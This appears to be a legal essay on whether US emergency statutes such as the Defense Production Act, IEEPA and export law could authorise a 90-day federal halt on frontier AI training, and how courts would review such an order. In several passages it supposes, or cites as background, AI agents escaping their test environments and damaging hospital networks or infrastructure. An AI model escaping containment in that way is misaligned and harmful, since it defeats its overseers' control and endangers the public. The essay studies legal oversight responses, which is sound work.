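Agencies have done well with the exception since 2024, but most of their wins do not favor the broad reading over its rivals. Mayfield rested on an express power to define terms, which every side accepts as a delegation. The fisheries statute allows measures that "are determined to be" necessary and appropriate, which at least comes close to a judgment clause, although it doesn't say who makes the determination. Its catch-all provision also has a specific subject, because it appears in a list of what a fishery plan may contain. Lesko supports the broad reading more strongly, because seven judges found a delegation in the pay statute even though it has neither a judgment clause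 nor a specific subject.

The Sixth Circuit took a narrower view in the hardship case, and each decision is binding within its own court. The Sixth Circuit covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, and a company with a data center in one of those states might try to sue there. The government would then have to distinguish a published opinion in which the court said a flexible term is never enough. The Federal Circuit's more generous view would not bind the Sixth Circuit, since the Federal Circuit hears appeals only on certain subjects, such as patents, veterans' benefits and federal pay.

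Judges also differ over how closely to examine the limits of a delegated power once they have found one. Elrod tested whether a minimum salary still matched the statute's wording, and Barrett rejected an entire ground for early release. Smith apparently saw little need for a separate inquiry. Rutherford gives challengers the stronger position, because it is the Supreme Court's most recent decision on the issue and the delegation in it was as explicit as any agency could want.

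So far, courts have mostly used the exception to uphold modest rules, such as a salary figure and a paperwork requirement. A company contesting an AI halt would probably concede that a flexible statute gave Commerce some discretion and focus on the limits of that discretion, an issue on which agencies have been losing.

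## What the emergency statutes grant

Most of the statutes proposed as a basis for an AI halt contain a judgment clause, so even Judge Thapar, who reads the discretion exception narrowly, would probably find that they delegate some choice. Each statute has a trigger, which defines when the power exists, and a verb and object, which define what the official may do and to what. The flexible term or judgment clause usually lets the official choose only whether to act and how far to go. Whether the verb covers an order to stop training is a question about the boundary of the power, so the judge decides it without deferring to the government.

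Suppose the rules of an apartment building let the manager "allocate parking spaces to the extent she thinks necessary for safety." She can reserve ten spaces for ambulances or thirty, and a tenant who thinks ten would have been enough has little basis to object. If she locks the garage for three months, the tenants will ask whether that is allocating at all, and she can't settle that question with her knowledge of fire safety.

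Six provisions matter most for an AI halt:

| Provision | Trigger | What the official may do | Words that leave a choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA section 101 | A national defense need, with or without a declared emergency | Put contracts first; "allocate materials, services, and facilities" | "as he shall deem necessary or appropriate" |
| DPA section 704 | None of its own | Issue regulations and orders to carry out the act | Whatever the President determines to be "appropriate" |
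| DPA section 705 | None of its own | Obtain information, require reports, inspect property | "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" |
| IEEPA | A declared emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad | Investigate, regulate or prohibit dealings in property with a foreign interest | "may"; regulations "as may be necessary" |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | A proclaimed war, disaster or other national emergency | "Suspend or amend" radio rules; close radio stations | "if he deems it necessary" |
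| Export Control Reform Act, emerging technologies | Technology essential to national security | Control exports and transfers abroad | "appropriate" controls |

### Section 101 of the Defense Production Act

Section 101, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Priority in contracts and orders*, gives the President two powers. The priorities power lets him make a company accept a contract and perform it ahead of other work if he deems this "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The allocation power lets him "allocate materials, services, and facilities" in whatever manner, on whatever conditions and "to such extent as he shall deem necessary or appropriate" for the same purpose.

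The government would have little trouble meeting the DPA's "national defense" requirement. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a memo for the Institute for Law & AI, point out that Congress has repeatedly widened the definition of that term. It now includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. If escaped AI agents had damaged hospital networks or a power grid, a judge would be unlikely to reject the President's view that the national defense called for a response.

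The Pentagon routinely uses the priorities power to have its orders filled first, including orders for software. The allocation power is much less familiar. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, recounts that officials used it in the Korean War to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian production. He cites James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the military appeals court, who found that presidents have barely used it since.

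Rozenshtein was writing about Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's threat, on February 24, 2026, to invoke the DPA unless Anthropic let the Pentagon use its models without the company's bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favored the government if it only wanted the existing model on new terms. If it wanted Anthropic to retrain the model, the company could argue that the government was demanding a new product, which the DPA does not clearly allow. He concluded that a demand becomes harder to defend the further it moves from priority access to something a company already sells. By that reasoning, an order to stop training would be hard to defend, because it would not seek access to any product.

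### Ordering computers to stand idle

The DPA's power to allocate materials, services and facilities covers both chips and data centers, because the act defines "materials" to include components and products, and "facilities" to include most kinds of building. Training is arguably a "service", since that definition includes the development of critical technology.

The problem is the verb "allocate," which ordinarily means to assign something to a person or a purpose. During the Korean War, officials cut the civilian supply of copper because weapons makers needed it. Under the 90-day order, nobody would receive the computing time that AI companies gave up.

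Government lawyers have two good answers. First, the President may allocate "upon such conditions" as he deems necessary, so Commerce could assign each data center's capacity to its present owner on condition that the owner doesn't use it for training above the threshold. Second, they could point to how officials have understood the power. In 2009 Congress told the agencies that hold it to issue rules on standards and procedures for using it. Under Commerce's rules, an allocation order may require a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or may forbid the use of selected facilities. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the allocation power to stop companies from exporting certain masks and gloves without its approval.

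These precedents show that an allocation can include a ban. But the 2020 ban kept masks in the country for American hospitals, and Commerce's rules likewise limit allocation to shortages that priority orders can't fix, or can't fix without badly disrupting normal supply. An AI halt would respond to a danger, not a shortage. Commerce could rewrite its rules, but section 101 requires it to follow the APA's rulemaking procedures, which normally include public comment. A judge also wouldn't have to accept Commerce's view of "allocate". Roberts gave most weight to agency readings from soon after a statute's passage, and Commerce issued these rules about sixty years after Congress passed the DPA.

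The history of the DPA also helps a company fighting a halt. In Rutherford, the sentencing case, Justice Barrett limited an express delegation because Congress had made a specific contrary decision. The company could similarly cite decisions that Congress made in 1953, as the Korean War was ending. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress then let several of the original powers expire, including those to requisition property and to set prices and wages. It also generally ended allocation in the civilian market, except in special cases of shortage. Congress thus kept the powers for supplying the military but gave up most of those for running the civilian economy.

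This evidence is weaker than Barrett's, because a temporary stop isn't a seizure and Congress left the broad words about manner, conditions and extent in place. But it makes the company's reading of "allocate" more natural, under which the government may decide who gets scarce resources and may forbid some uses to free those resources for others.

### Keeping the computers busy

Bullock and colleagues describe two less direct routes. The government could allocate scarce chips only to companies that met safety requirements, or it could order companies that did not meet them to put other work ahead of dangerous models.

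The second route would fit the statute better than an order to stand idle. After the incident, Commerce could halt training by placing priority orders that occupied the same data centers with 90 days of defensive work, such as searching hospital software for the flaws that the escaped agents had exploited. The government would need enough real work to fill some of the largest data centers in the world, and would have to pay for it. A company could also object that the work was a pretext. As Rozenshtein notes, Commerce's rules let a company reject an order for a service it does not perform, unless Commerce directs otherwise. A laboratory that rents all its computing for its own research might try that defense.

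Bullock and colleagues call such uses of Title I, the part of the DPA that contains section 101, unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely. They note that even in the pandemic, the government used the priorities power to make companies produce more, not to restrict them. The DPA's latest uses fit that pattern. In October 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*, the administration turned to DPA funding to raise oil refineries' output. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that administrations of both parties have used the act to subsidize favored industries under an ever wider idea of national defense. A judge would find plenty of evidence that presidents stretch the act's national defense requirement, but much less that they use the act to restrict production.

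### The limit on civilian markets

Section 101(b) bars the President from using either power to "control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market" without making two findings. The President must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that the government can't meet its defense needs for the material without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause "appreciable hardship".

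The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these findings as a condition for using Title I at all. The statute's text is narrower and mentions only the general distribution of a material. The government could therefore argue that a halt does not need the findings, because anyone could still buy and sell chips during the 90 days and the order would control only what their owners did with them. Congress added "services" to the allocation power in 1991 but not to section 101(b), so an order about data centers and training services might fall entirely outside the limit.

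The government weakens its case that a halt is an allocation when it argues that the halt does not control the distribution of anything.

If the findings were necessary, the judgment clause ("unless the President finds") would protect the first finding. In March 2020 President Trump declared in a single sentence that the health resources needed against COVID-19, including protective equipment and ventilators, met the test. He could write a similar sentence about advanced AI chips. The second finding would be harder to make because it presupposes that the national defense requires the material for something, while a halt on safety grounds requires only that companies stop using it. The President could make the finding more easily if the military or a cybersecurity agency wanted the computers, as would be the case if the government chose to keep them running.

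The smaller hypothetical order, a pause for one model at one company, would almost certainly fall outside section 101(b), because restricting one company's chips would not control the general distribution of chips. But Commerce's rules call for spreading the burden of allocation fairly among suppliers, and a company ordered to pause alone could hold Commerce to those rules.

### Orders and reports under sections 704 and 705

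Section 704 lets the President issue the regulations and orders that he determines to be appropriate to carry out the DPA. Thapar would read such a power more generously than Hickman and Wildermuth. For an AI halt, however, their disagreement matters less than the requirement that the regulations and orders carry out the act. Section 704 would help Commerce with details such as how companies prove that they have stopped, but only if "allocate" covers a halt.

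Section 705 is a much better basis for the last hypothetical order, which would make companies report large training runs without stopping them. It lets the President obtain information, require reports and inspect "premises or property" as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to enforce or administer the DPA, according to the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. The power to require reports covers exactly what the order would do. According to the text in FindLaw, the power to obtain information includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. A company might still dispute the purpose of the reports, because section 705 lets the President collect information for the DPA's purposes, not for AI safety in general.

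Biden's 2023 order used this power, but no court ruled on it. It required companies developing models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to report, on an ongoing basis, their training plans, test results, and protections against model theft. The order did not name a section of the DPA, but Bullock and colleagues infer from its wording, and from the Commerce Secretary's description of it as a survey, that it relied mainly on section 705. By January 29, 2024, Commerce had begun demanding reports without publishing a rule. In September 2024 it proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025 before the rule became final.

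Opponents of the order argued that the DPA is about production, not restriction, and that AI was not a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues found both arguments dubious, because safety testing is as much a part of making a sophisticated product as any other step and Section 705 does not require an emergency. But they conceded that Biden's use of the section was unusual. Commerce had mostly used it for one-time surveys of an industry, such as a 1994 assessment of the AI sector, while the new duty had no end date. In 1992, President George H. W. Bush had objected to collecting even ordinary industrial data from companies in peacetime.

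Ball and Frazier (2026) take a stricter view in *Kicking the Tires*. They describe Title VII, which contains section 705, as a set of provisions meant to help administer the DPA, not to grant large new powers. They argue that forcing a company to hand over a model for testing does not fit neatly anywhere in the act. The government could answer that section 705 lets it inspect property and that a model is property. Even so, inspecting a model on the company's premises seems closer to the text than requiring the company to submit every model for approval, because the section gives the government no power to withhold permission.

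### The 2024 memo and its critics

Bullock and colleagues are usually the starting point for people who think the government could act against dangerous AI without a new law. They asked whether existing statutes could support a full system for licensing powerful chips and the training and release of frontier models, and their short answer was no. They rated it "reasonably likely" that officials would try to use the DPA further, but declined to estimate how lawsuits would end.

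The memo also appeared in July 2024, within weeks of Loper Bright, before lower courts had begun to work out what the discretion exception allows. Its optimistic assessment of reporting has held up well. Its discussion of Title I is better read as a list of legal theories a determined administration might try.

Ball and Frazier reached their sceptical view in May 2026, when the administration was considering mandatory review of new models. They expected the President to struggle to find a clear basis in the DPA for testing a model that had little direct connection to a particular defense effort. They dismissed IEEPA and the Communications Act in two sentences, saying they required stretched readings that courts would probably reject. Their case is persuasive on licensing but applies less clearly after a disaster. Once an AI system has damaged critical infrastructure, a response to the damage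 has the connection to national defense that a routine review lacks. The President would then meet the DPA's condition for acting, but would still need statutory language that authorizes a halt to training.

*Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reported in September that Trump regarded the Defense Production Act as one of the existing laws that could rein in AI. Experts warned in the article that nobody had tested such Cold War tools against frontier models.

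### The foreign interest in IEEPA

IEEPA has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Its verbs suit a training halt well. After declaring an emergency, the President may "regulate" or "prohibit", among other things, the "use" of property, so an order not to use certain chips for training would need no argument about idleness. But a foreign country or foreign national must have an interest in the property. The threat must also be "unusual and extraordinary" and come at least in substantial part from outside the United States.

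If an American company's AI agents escape from an American data center because of careless testing, the threat is domestic. The President might cite the real threat that foreign governments could steal the models or copy the attack, but a halt aimed at the American incident would not address it. IEEPA allows the President to use its powers only to deal with the declared threat. The government's case would be far stronger if a foreign intelligence service had stolen a partly trained model or taken control of the agents.

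The foreign interest could come from a laboratory's investors or customers. OpenAI and Anthropic have taken money from investment funds in the Gulf states, and foreign customers pay to use their models. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), a federal appeals court let the Treasury freeze the assets of an Illinois charity whose money went to people abroad. Judge Frank Easterbrook reasoned that the beneficial interest mattered, not the bare legal title. If courts applied that reasoning broadly, a Gulf fund's stake might give it an interest in a laboratory's chips.

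There are good reasons to resist that step. Shareholders do not ordinarily own any of a company's equipment, and the charity held its money for the benefit of foreigners, while an AI laboratory runs its chips for itself. If any foreign investment were enough, IEEPA would reach most large American companies, and the requirement of a foreign interest would exclude very little. The resulting halt would also be odd, because a laboratory with foreign shareholders would have to stop while a competitor with only American owners could continue an equally dangerous run.

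IEEPA gives the government one advantage that the DPA does not, because it lets the President issue regulations "prescribing definitions". That power is close to the instruction in Batterton that left the meaning of "unemployment" to the Secretary. The Treasury has long defined an "interest" in property very broadly in its sanctions rules. After Rutherford, however, judges set limits on even an express power to define a term, and a definition that treated every company with a foreign shareholder as foreign would give a court reason to set one. The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling against Trump's emergency tariffs also concerned the scope of IEEPA's verbs.

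An emergency order can fail because it covers something the statute exempts. In 2020 Trump declared that Chinese-owned apps threatened national security, and Commerce ordered American app stores to stop offering TikTok. Judge Carl Nichols did not question the emergency, but he blocked the order because IEEPA denies the President power to regulate, even indirectly, personal communications or the exchange of informational materials such as films and photographs. An AI company might argue that a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are informational materials too. That argument would be stronger against a ban on sending a model abroad than against a ban on training one.

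IEEPA fits foreign training much better. In January 2024 Commerce relied on it to propose requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models that could be used in cyberattacks. A halt limited to such customers would involve foreigners, their dealings with American companies and, quite possibly, a foreign threat. But it would not apply to the leading American laboratories' training runs.

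### Radio stations and exports

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 has the broadest trigger of the emergency laws. The President must first proclaim that the country faces war or the threat of it, a public danger or disaster, or some "other national emergency". He may then act "if he deems it necessary" for national security or defense, for as long as he sees fit.

Bullock and colleagues mention the theory that this section lets the President shut down computers, because it covers "devices" that emit electromagnetic radiation, as all computers do. They thought the government was unlikely to use it, and the section's wording explains why. The President may suspend or amend the Federal Communications Commission's rules for such devices, but those rules deal with matters like radio interference. He may close radio stations, but the only other devices he may close are those suitable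 as navigational aids at more than five miles. Congress added that language in 1951, when officials feared that enemy bombers could steer by American signals. A data center isn't a navigational aid, so the President can't use this power to close one, even if he considers it necessary.

A neighboring subsection covers wire communication, including the closing of facilities, and might let the government cut a data center off from the internet. But its trigger is much narrower, because the bill text printed by Congress requires the President to proclaim "a state or threat of war involving the United States". Disconnecting a data center might contain escaped agents, but it would not necessarily stop a training run, since its computers could keep working on data they already held. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) warns that the President's communications powers are sweeping and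 perhaps troubling, but still describes them mainly as powers over phone companies and communications rules.

The Export Control Reform Act, the basis of the June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models, does not require an emergency. It directs Commerce to place "appropriate" controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Under the broad reading, that word would give Commerce considerable choice over which countries to cover and what licenses to require. But the controls must apply to exports, reexports or transfers within a foreign country. The act also covers certain activities by Americans, but these are limited to work on nuclear devices, missiles, chemical and biological weapons and a few other subjects, which do not include training an AI model.

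Commerce could still slow training indirectly. Bullock and colleagues explain that letting a foreign national in the United States see controlled technology can count as an export. If Commerce put an unfinished model under export controls, a laboratory would have to keep its foreign researchers away from it until they got licenses. For some laboratories, losing those researchers might disrupt the work enough to amount to a pause. For others it would be an inconvenience, and a laboratory staffed entirely by Americans could continue as before. Export law is therefore a more plausible basis for pausing a single model than for the nationwide order.

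### The 2026 vetting arrangements

The federal government's current arrangements for checking new models appear to avoid these boundary disputes by relying on companies' consent. Ball and Frazier proposed a similar arrangement in May 2026, after Anthropic held back its Mythos model because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Leading laboratories were already letting the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, test their models, and Ball and Frazier suggested that the companies agree to testing two or three weeks before a general release.

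If the tests showed a serious danger, the Secretary of Homeland Security could consider declaring a "significant incident" under the Homeland Security Act. The term covers incidents likely to harm national security, the economy or public health, and the Secretary must determine that the incident is likely to occur imminently. A frontier model with strong hacking skills could plausibly meet these conditions. But the declaration would only make money available to help possible victims find and repair weaknesses, and would not give the Secretary power to stop the company.

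In June the administration issued Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security, and then drew up a framework for frontier models. Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, published on October 13. The administration had not released the framework by then, so outsiders did not know which models it covered, who could see it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments.

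The framework's legal basis is therefore unclear too. An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it can't create a duty for private companies unless the Constitution or a statute gives the President that power. Trump disclaimed mandatory licensing in June, which suggests that the framework depends on companies' agreement. They may agree partly because of what could happen if they refuse. Commerce kept the right to reimpose export controls on Anthropic. Discussing Hegseth's threat, Rozenshtein quotes Baker's point that having a possible legal power can be enough to get results "without invoking the law". The government might obtain a short pause the same way, without a court ruling on what "allocate" means.

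Under section 708 of the DPA, companies that make a voluntary agreement with the President's approval gain a defense against antitrust suits. Bullock and colleagues suggest that AI companies could use this provision to agree on a pause or on a pace for larger training runs.

### Old laws and new problems

On the broad reading, Congress used flexible words in an old statute to leave room for the unforeseen. The law professors Jonathan Adler and Christopher Walker have raised the opposing worry, notably in *Delegation and Time* (2020), that agencies use broad powers from decades ago to deal with problems that the Congress of the time never considered, and that today's Congress may not support what they do. Adler and Walker wanted Congress to give major statutes expiry dates, so that it would regularly have to decide whether the old grants still made sense. They did not conclude that judges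 should read every old statute as narrowly as possible.

IEEPA, the Communications Act and the Export Control Reform Act have no expiration date. The DPA does, and Congress has renewed it at least 53 times by Taxpayers for Common Sense's count. The government could cite those renewals in court, because Congress has extended the DPA since Biden used it for AI reporting and did not rule out that use. Congress also kept the allocation power after learning that Commerce's rules let an allocation order stop production.

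Recent renewals show less deliberation than Adler and Walker had in mind. The DPA lapsed in October and November 2025. In December, the annual defense authorization law moved the DPA's expiry date from January 30 to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The next extension was a single sentence in a stopgap spending bill. In the draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), that sentence came between items on a food aid program and fees for chemical safety reviews. Changing a date this way is very little evidence of whether Congress thought "allocate" covered an AI halt.

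A pending bill would extend the DPA to 2031 and confine Title I to declared national emergencies, declared natural disasters and public health emergencies. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 on April 15, 2026, but it had no Senate companion by mid-August. The bill would limit control of a material's general distribution in the civilian market to one year, with a possible extension of 180 days (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). A 90-day halt would fit within that limit, and an AI disaster serious enough to prompt one would probably lead the President to declare an emergency anyway. The bill would therefore do little to prevent the 90-day order.

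### The December deadline

The President signed the stopgap law on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The law and the DPA's main powers both expire on December 11, 2026. As of November 30, Congress had not passed another extension. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that lawmakers expected to pass another stopgap lasting until February or March. Such a bill could also extend the DPA, as the last one did.

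If it does not, sections 101 and 704 of the DPA will lapse, but the voluntary agreements provision will not. The information power in section 705 continues for two years after the rest of the act, so the government could still demand reports, though a company would question what part of the act was left to administer.

A mandatory halt would be much more vulnerable to a lapse, because orders under section 101 depend on a power that would no longer exist. The DPA protects the carrying out of any contract, guarantee, commitment or "other obligation entered into" before it lapses, as quoted in Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act lapse effects on rated contracts and orders*. A priority contract for defensive computing easily fits that language, but a ban on training is not something a company enters into. A 90-day order issued in the first days of December could therefore lose its force within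 a week or so.

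## Who gives the order and what review applies

Loper Bright interprets section 706 of the APA, and the Congressional Research Service notes that this section applies only to cases under that act. If Commerce orders the 90-day halt, a court would normally decide the limits of Commerce's power for itself and then review the department's reasons. A company may lose the review of reasons if the President signs the order himself, and it may lose most of the remaining review if Congress has exempted the statute from the APA.

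### A President is not an agency

For the 1990 census, the Secretary of Commerce assigned overseas military personnel to particular states, which moved a seat in the House of Representatives from Massachusetts to Washington State. Massachusetts sued, and the trial court found the decision arbitrary. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court ruled for the government, holding that the Secretary's report was not a final action because the President could still revise it before sending the numbers to Congress. Massachusetts also could not use the APA against the President, because the act does not expressly count him as an "agency".

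Franklin is still the law, but the law review article *Constraining the Statutory President* argues that its holding conflicts with the APA's plain language. The article objects that a President can use a power Congress gave him to make important policy without involving the public or explaining the decision, both of which an agency must do.

The Supreme Court extended the point two years later in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a dispute over the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard. Under a 1990 statute, an independent commission drew up a list of military bases to close, and the President had to accept or reject the whole list. The shipyard's defenders alleged that the commission had met privately with the Navy and withheld information until after its public hearings. Chief Justice Rehnquist held that courts could not hear the complaint because the statute let the President approve the list for whatever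 reason he saw fit. How the President used that discretion was "not a matter for our review". Rehnquist also refused to treat every presidential violation of a statute as a violation of the Constitution. But he assumed, without deciding, that courts could hear some claims that a President had broken a statute.

Dalton makes the discretion exception more useful to a President than to an agency. Section 101 of the DPA lets the President allocate "to such extent as he shall deem necessary or appropriate". If Commerce ordered a 90-day halt under that language, it would have to explain why it chose 90 days, whereas a company challenging the same order from the President would probably have to show that the statute did not permit a halt at all.

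### Suing the officials who carry it out

A company can challenge a presidential order by suing the officials who enforce it. Lawfare's *NRC v. Texas and Nonstatutory Review of Executive Action* describes two ways to do this. The company can bring an APA claim against the agency over the steps it takes to carry out the order, or it can ask for nonstatutory review, an older power of the courts to stop officials from acting unlawfully even when no statute provides for a lawsuit. In either case, the judge would direct any injunction at the officials, because the Supreme Court has strongly indicated that courts may not directly enjoin a President.

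Harvard used both in 2025. In May, the Department of Homeland Security revoked the university's certification to enroll foreign students, and Harvard won a temporary restraining order. On June 4, President Trump issued a proclamation barring the students from entering the country. Harvard challenged that too, and the judge barred officials from carrying it out.

An APA claim against Commerce would achieve less if the President had already fixed the length of the halt and the computing threshold. The government would argue that Commerce had made no choice that a court could call arbitrary. It might also argue that Commerce acts as the President whenever it uses a power that Congress gave to him, as it would under the DPA. Judges have disagreed about a similar argument in cases on permits for cross-border pipelines and bridges, which the State Department issued under authority delegated by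 the President. Some trial judges in Washington treated the permits as presidential acts outside the APA. But a judge in Montana reviewed the Keystone XL pipeline's permit under the APA and blocked construction in 2018. Trump then issued a new permit himself.

The government's argument is weaker for the DPA because the power to allocate comes entirely from Congress, whereas Presidents had issued border permits under their own constitutional authority over foreign affairs. Still, the Keystone episode shows that a President who loses in court under the APA can sign the next order personally.

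Heath (2026) criticized Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI on related grounds, objecting in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that it relied on broad executive discretion and was meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

### Which statutes Congress exempted

The APA has separate provisions on how agencies make rules (including public comment) and on how courts review them, and Congress can switch off either part. It treated the three main emergency statutes differently:

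| Statute | APA rulemaking procedures | APA review by a court |
|---|---|---|
| DPA | Mostly off, but the act has its own comment rule | On |
| IEEPA | On, though the government may claim the APA's foreign affairs exemption | On for agencies |
| Export Control Reform Act | Off | Off, with two narrow exceptions |

Section 709 of the DPA (*Public participation in rulemaking* in the U.S. Code) exempts regulations from the APA's procedural sections but not from its sections on judicial review. Congress adopted this exemption in 1992 to replace a broader one that excluded nearly everything done under the DPA from the APA, which makes it hard to argue that Congress wanted to bar judicial review.

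Section 709 requires at least 30 days of public comment. An official can waive the wait by finding that "urgent and compelling circumstances" make it impracticable, but the regulation must then be temporary, and the official must publish the finding with brief reasons. Commerce could impose a halt within days, take comments during the first month and publish its answers before the 90 days ended. Taking and answering comments would also weaken the procedural objection under Stephenson's test, in which a line that an agency draws without public input gets less respect. But the exemption would not help Commerce rewrite its standing rules on allocation, because section 101 separately requires APA rulemaking for those.

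IEEPA has no comparable exemption. Agencies acting under it often skip public comment by relying on the APA's exception for military and foreign affairs functions. Courts tend to read that exception narrowly, and it would be a poor fit for a halt at American data centers.

The Export Control Reform Act is much more favorable to the government. In the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure*, Congress exempted functions under the act from APA rulemaking and review. A company can still claim that Commerce acted beyond its powers (ultra vires), but the test is hard to meet. *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, involved a company that ran a spinning mill in Xinjiang. Commerce had put the company on the Entity List, which bars foreign companies from receiving American exports, because of alleged forced labor.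 The company pointed out that the provision on the list refers to a policy about weapons, terrorism, hostile military programs and attacks on infrastructure. Congress had mentioned human rights in a different subsection.

That argument might have been respectable under Chevron, but Judge Katsas held that the company had to show much more than an ordinary mistake of interpretation. It had to show that Commerce had plainly exceeded its powers and violated a "clear and mandatory" prohibition. His court had earlier called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass". The company lost, partly because the act lets Commerce take any other action "necessary to carry out" its provisions and did not forbid listing companies over human rights.

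Loper Bright does not seem to have relaxed this test. The Supreme Court (2025) repeated it in a dispute over storing nuclear waste, and warned against presenting an ordinary argument about statutory authority as an ultra vires claim. *Contrary to National Security*, an article on the Entity List, finds that companies have struggled to challenge their listings, though some have made compelling arguments about due process.

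Anthropic would have faced the same obstacle if it had sued over the June controls. Rozenshtein doubted that using a model remotely counts as an export, and a court reviewing that question independently could have ruled for Anthropic for that reason. Under the ultra vires test, Anthropic would have needed to identify a specific prohibition that Commerce had violated or rely on the Constitution. Even an attempt to halt domestic training under export law might survive in court longer than it should, because the act does not expressly forbid one.

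An agency's action can also escape review because the statute authorizing it is too loose. The APA's judicial review provisions do not apply where the law commits an action to the agency's discretion. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court applied this exception to the CIA Director's power to dismiss employees. The statute let him dismiss an employee when he "shall deem" it necessary or advisable in the interests of the United States, which left a court "no law to apply". The dismissed employee could still bring constitutional claims.

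The wording of the statute in Webster closely resembles section 101 of the DPA. Thapar reads a judgment clause as a sign that a statute delegates a choice, but another judge could read the same clause as barring review of that choice. Webster probably would not shield an order by Commerce from review, though, because the Supreme Court now reads the exception to judicial review narrowly, and a court could measure the order against the DPA's definition of "national defense" and its limits on control of the civilian market.

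### Independent judgment outside the APA

The Supreme Court's tariff decision, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), is the best evidence of how judges would interpret an emergency statute when the President has acted. Trump had declared emergencies over drugs and trade deficits and imposed tariffs under IEEPA, including at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners. Six justices held that the power to "regulate" importation does not include tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts did not cite Loper Bright. He relied on dictionaries, the verbs listed alongside "regulate" and other statutes, and he gave no deference to the President's reading. He disclaimed any special competence in economics or foreign affairs but said judges must still decide whether the statute authorizes the act.

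Lower courts had used a softer test in trade cases. Since 1985 the Federal Circuit has set aside certain presidential trade actions only for a "clear misconstruction" of the statute, a serious procedural violation or action outside delegated authority. About six weeks after Loper Bright, the court addressed a request to replace that test in *Solar Energy Industries Association v. US* (2024), a case about Trump's decision to restore duties on two-sided solar panels. *Is Trade Special?* (2025) argues that Loper Bright leaves no room for such deference, because courts had adopted the attitude behind Chevron or a more deferential one. *Why Trade Cases May Put Maple Leaf Deference On Review*, an article from the law firm Wiley, relies on Roberts's remark that a statute has a best reading in an agency case "as in any other".

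That remark matters because section 706 does not bind a court reviewing the President. Roberts also based his reading of section 706 on judicial practice going back to *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), and that practice does not depend on who misread the statute. A judge therefore seems likely to decide independently whether "allocate" covers a training ban, whoever signed the order.

Learning Resources also helps the government in one respect. The government's lawyers had cited an older decision upholding import fees under a trade law that lets the President take such action "as he deems necessary". Roberts distinguished that decision partly because IEEPA lacks such "sweeping, discretion-conferring language". Section 101 of the DPA has language of that kind. But the trade law also mentioned duties in a nearby provision, so it was natural to read the President's power as covering fees. Nothing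 near "allocate" in the DPA mentions stopping work because it is dangerous.

### What Commerce would have to show

Where APA review applies, a court could still strike down a halt within Commerce's power if the department's reasoning was poor. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The Transportation Department had required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts. Carmakers planned to put detachable automatic belts in almost all of them, and in 1981 the department's safety agency withdrew the requirement because it no longer expected much benefit. Insurers sued, and the Supreme Court held unanimously that the agency had acted arbitrarily because it never considered requiring airbags alone.

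Under State Farm, an agency must examine the relevant data and explain the rational connection between the facts it found and its choice. It fails this test if it relies on factors Congress did not want it to consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem, or offers an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is too implausible to reflect expertise. The Court accepted that regulators often have to act before the data are conclusive, but an agency cannot justify its decision merely by citing "substantial uncertainty."

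Commerce would have plenty of evidence of danger, starting with the incident that prompted the order. To show that the incident was not a freak accident, it could point to the July attack on Hugging Face, the escaped OpenAI agents that Sanders cited for his bill, and the hacking skill that led Anthropic to hold back Mythos. Commerce could add Amodei's September essay and test results from its own Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

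An essay by a chief executive or a senator's press release shows that informed people are worried, but Commerce would need the underlying logs and test results to determine what went wrong. It could use section 705 of the DPA to demand them. If the evidence is classified, IEEPA expressly allows the government to show it to the judge alone, though a company would object that it could not respond to evidence it had not seen.

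The record would be weakest in showing that a halt to training would address the danger. The Hugging Face attack and the worry about Mythos both involved models that could already act, and stopping the training of new models would not disable those. A company would say that the obvious remedy was to disconnect the agents and secure their test environments. Commerce could reasonably answer that developers often train models by having them carry out tasks on computers, so a model can do damage before training ends. It could also say that each new model is harder to contain, and that laboratories should not build a stronger one until they know why the last one escaped. But Commerce would have to explain this in the order and support it with evidence from training runs, not only from tests and public use.

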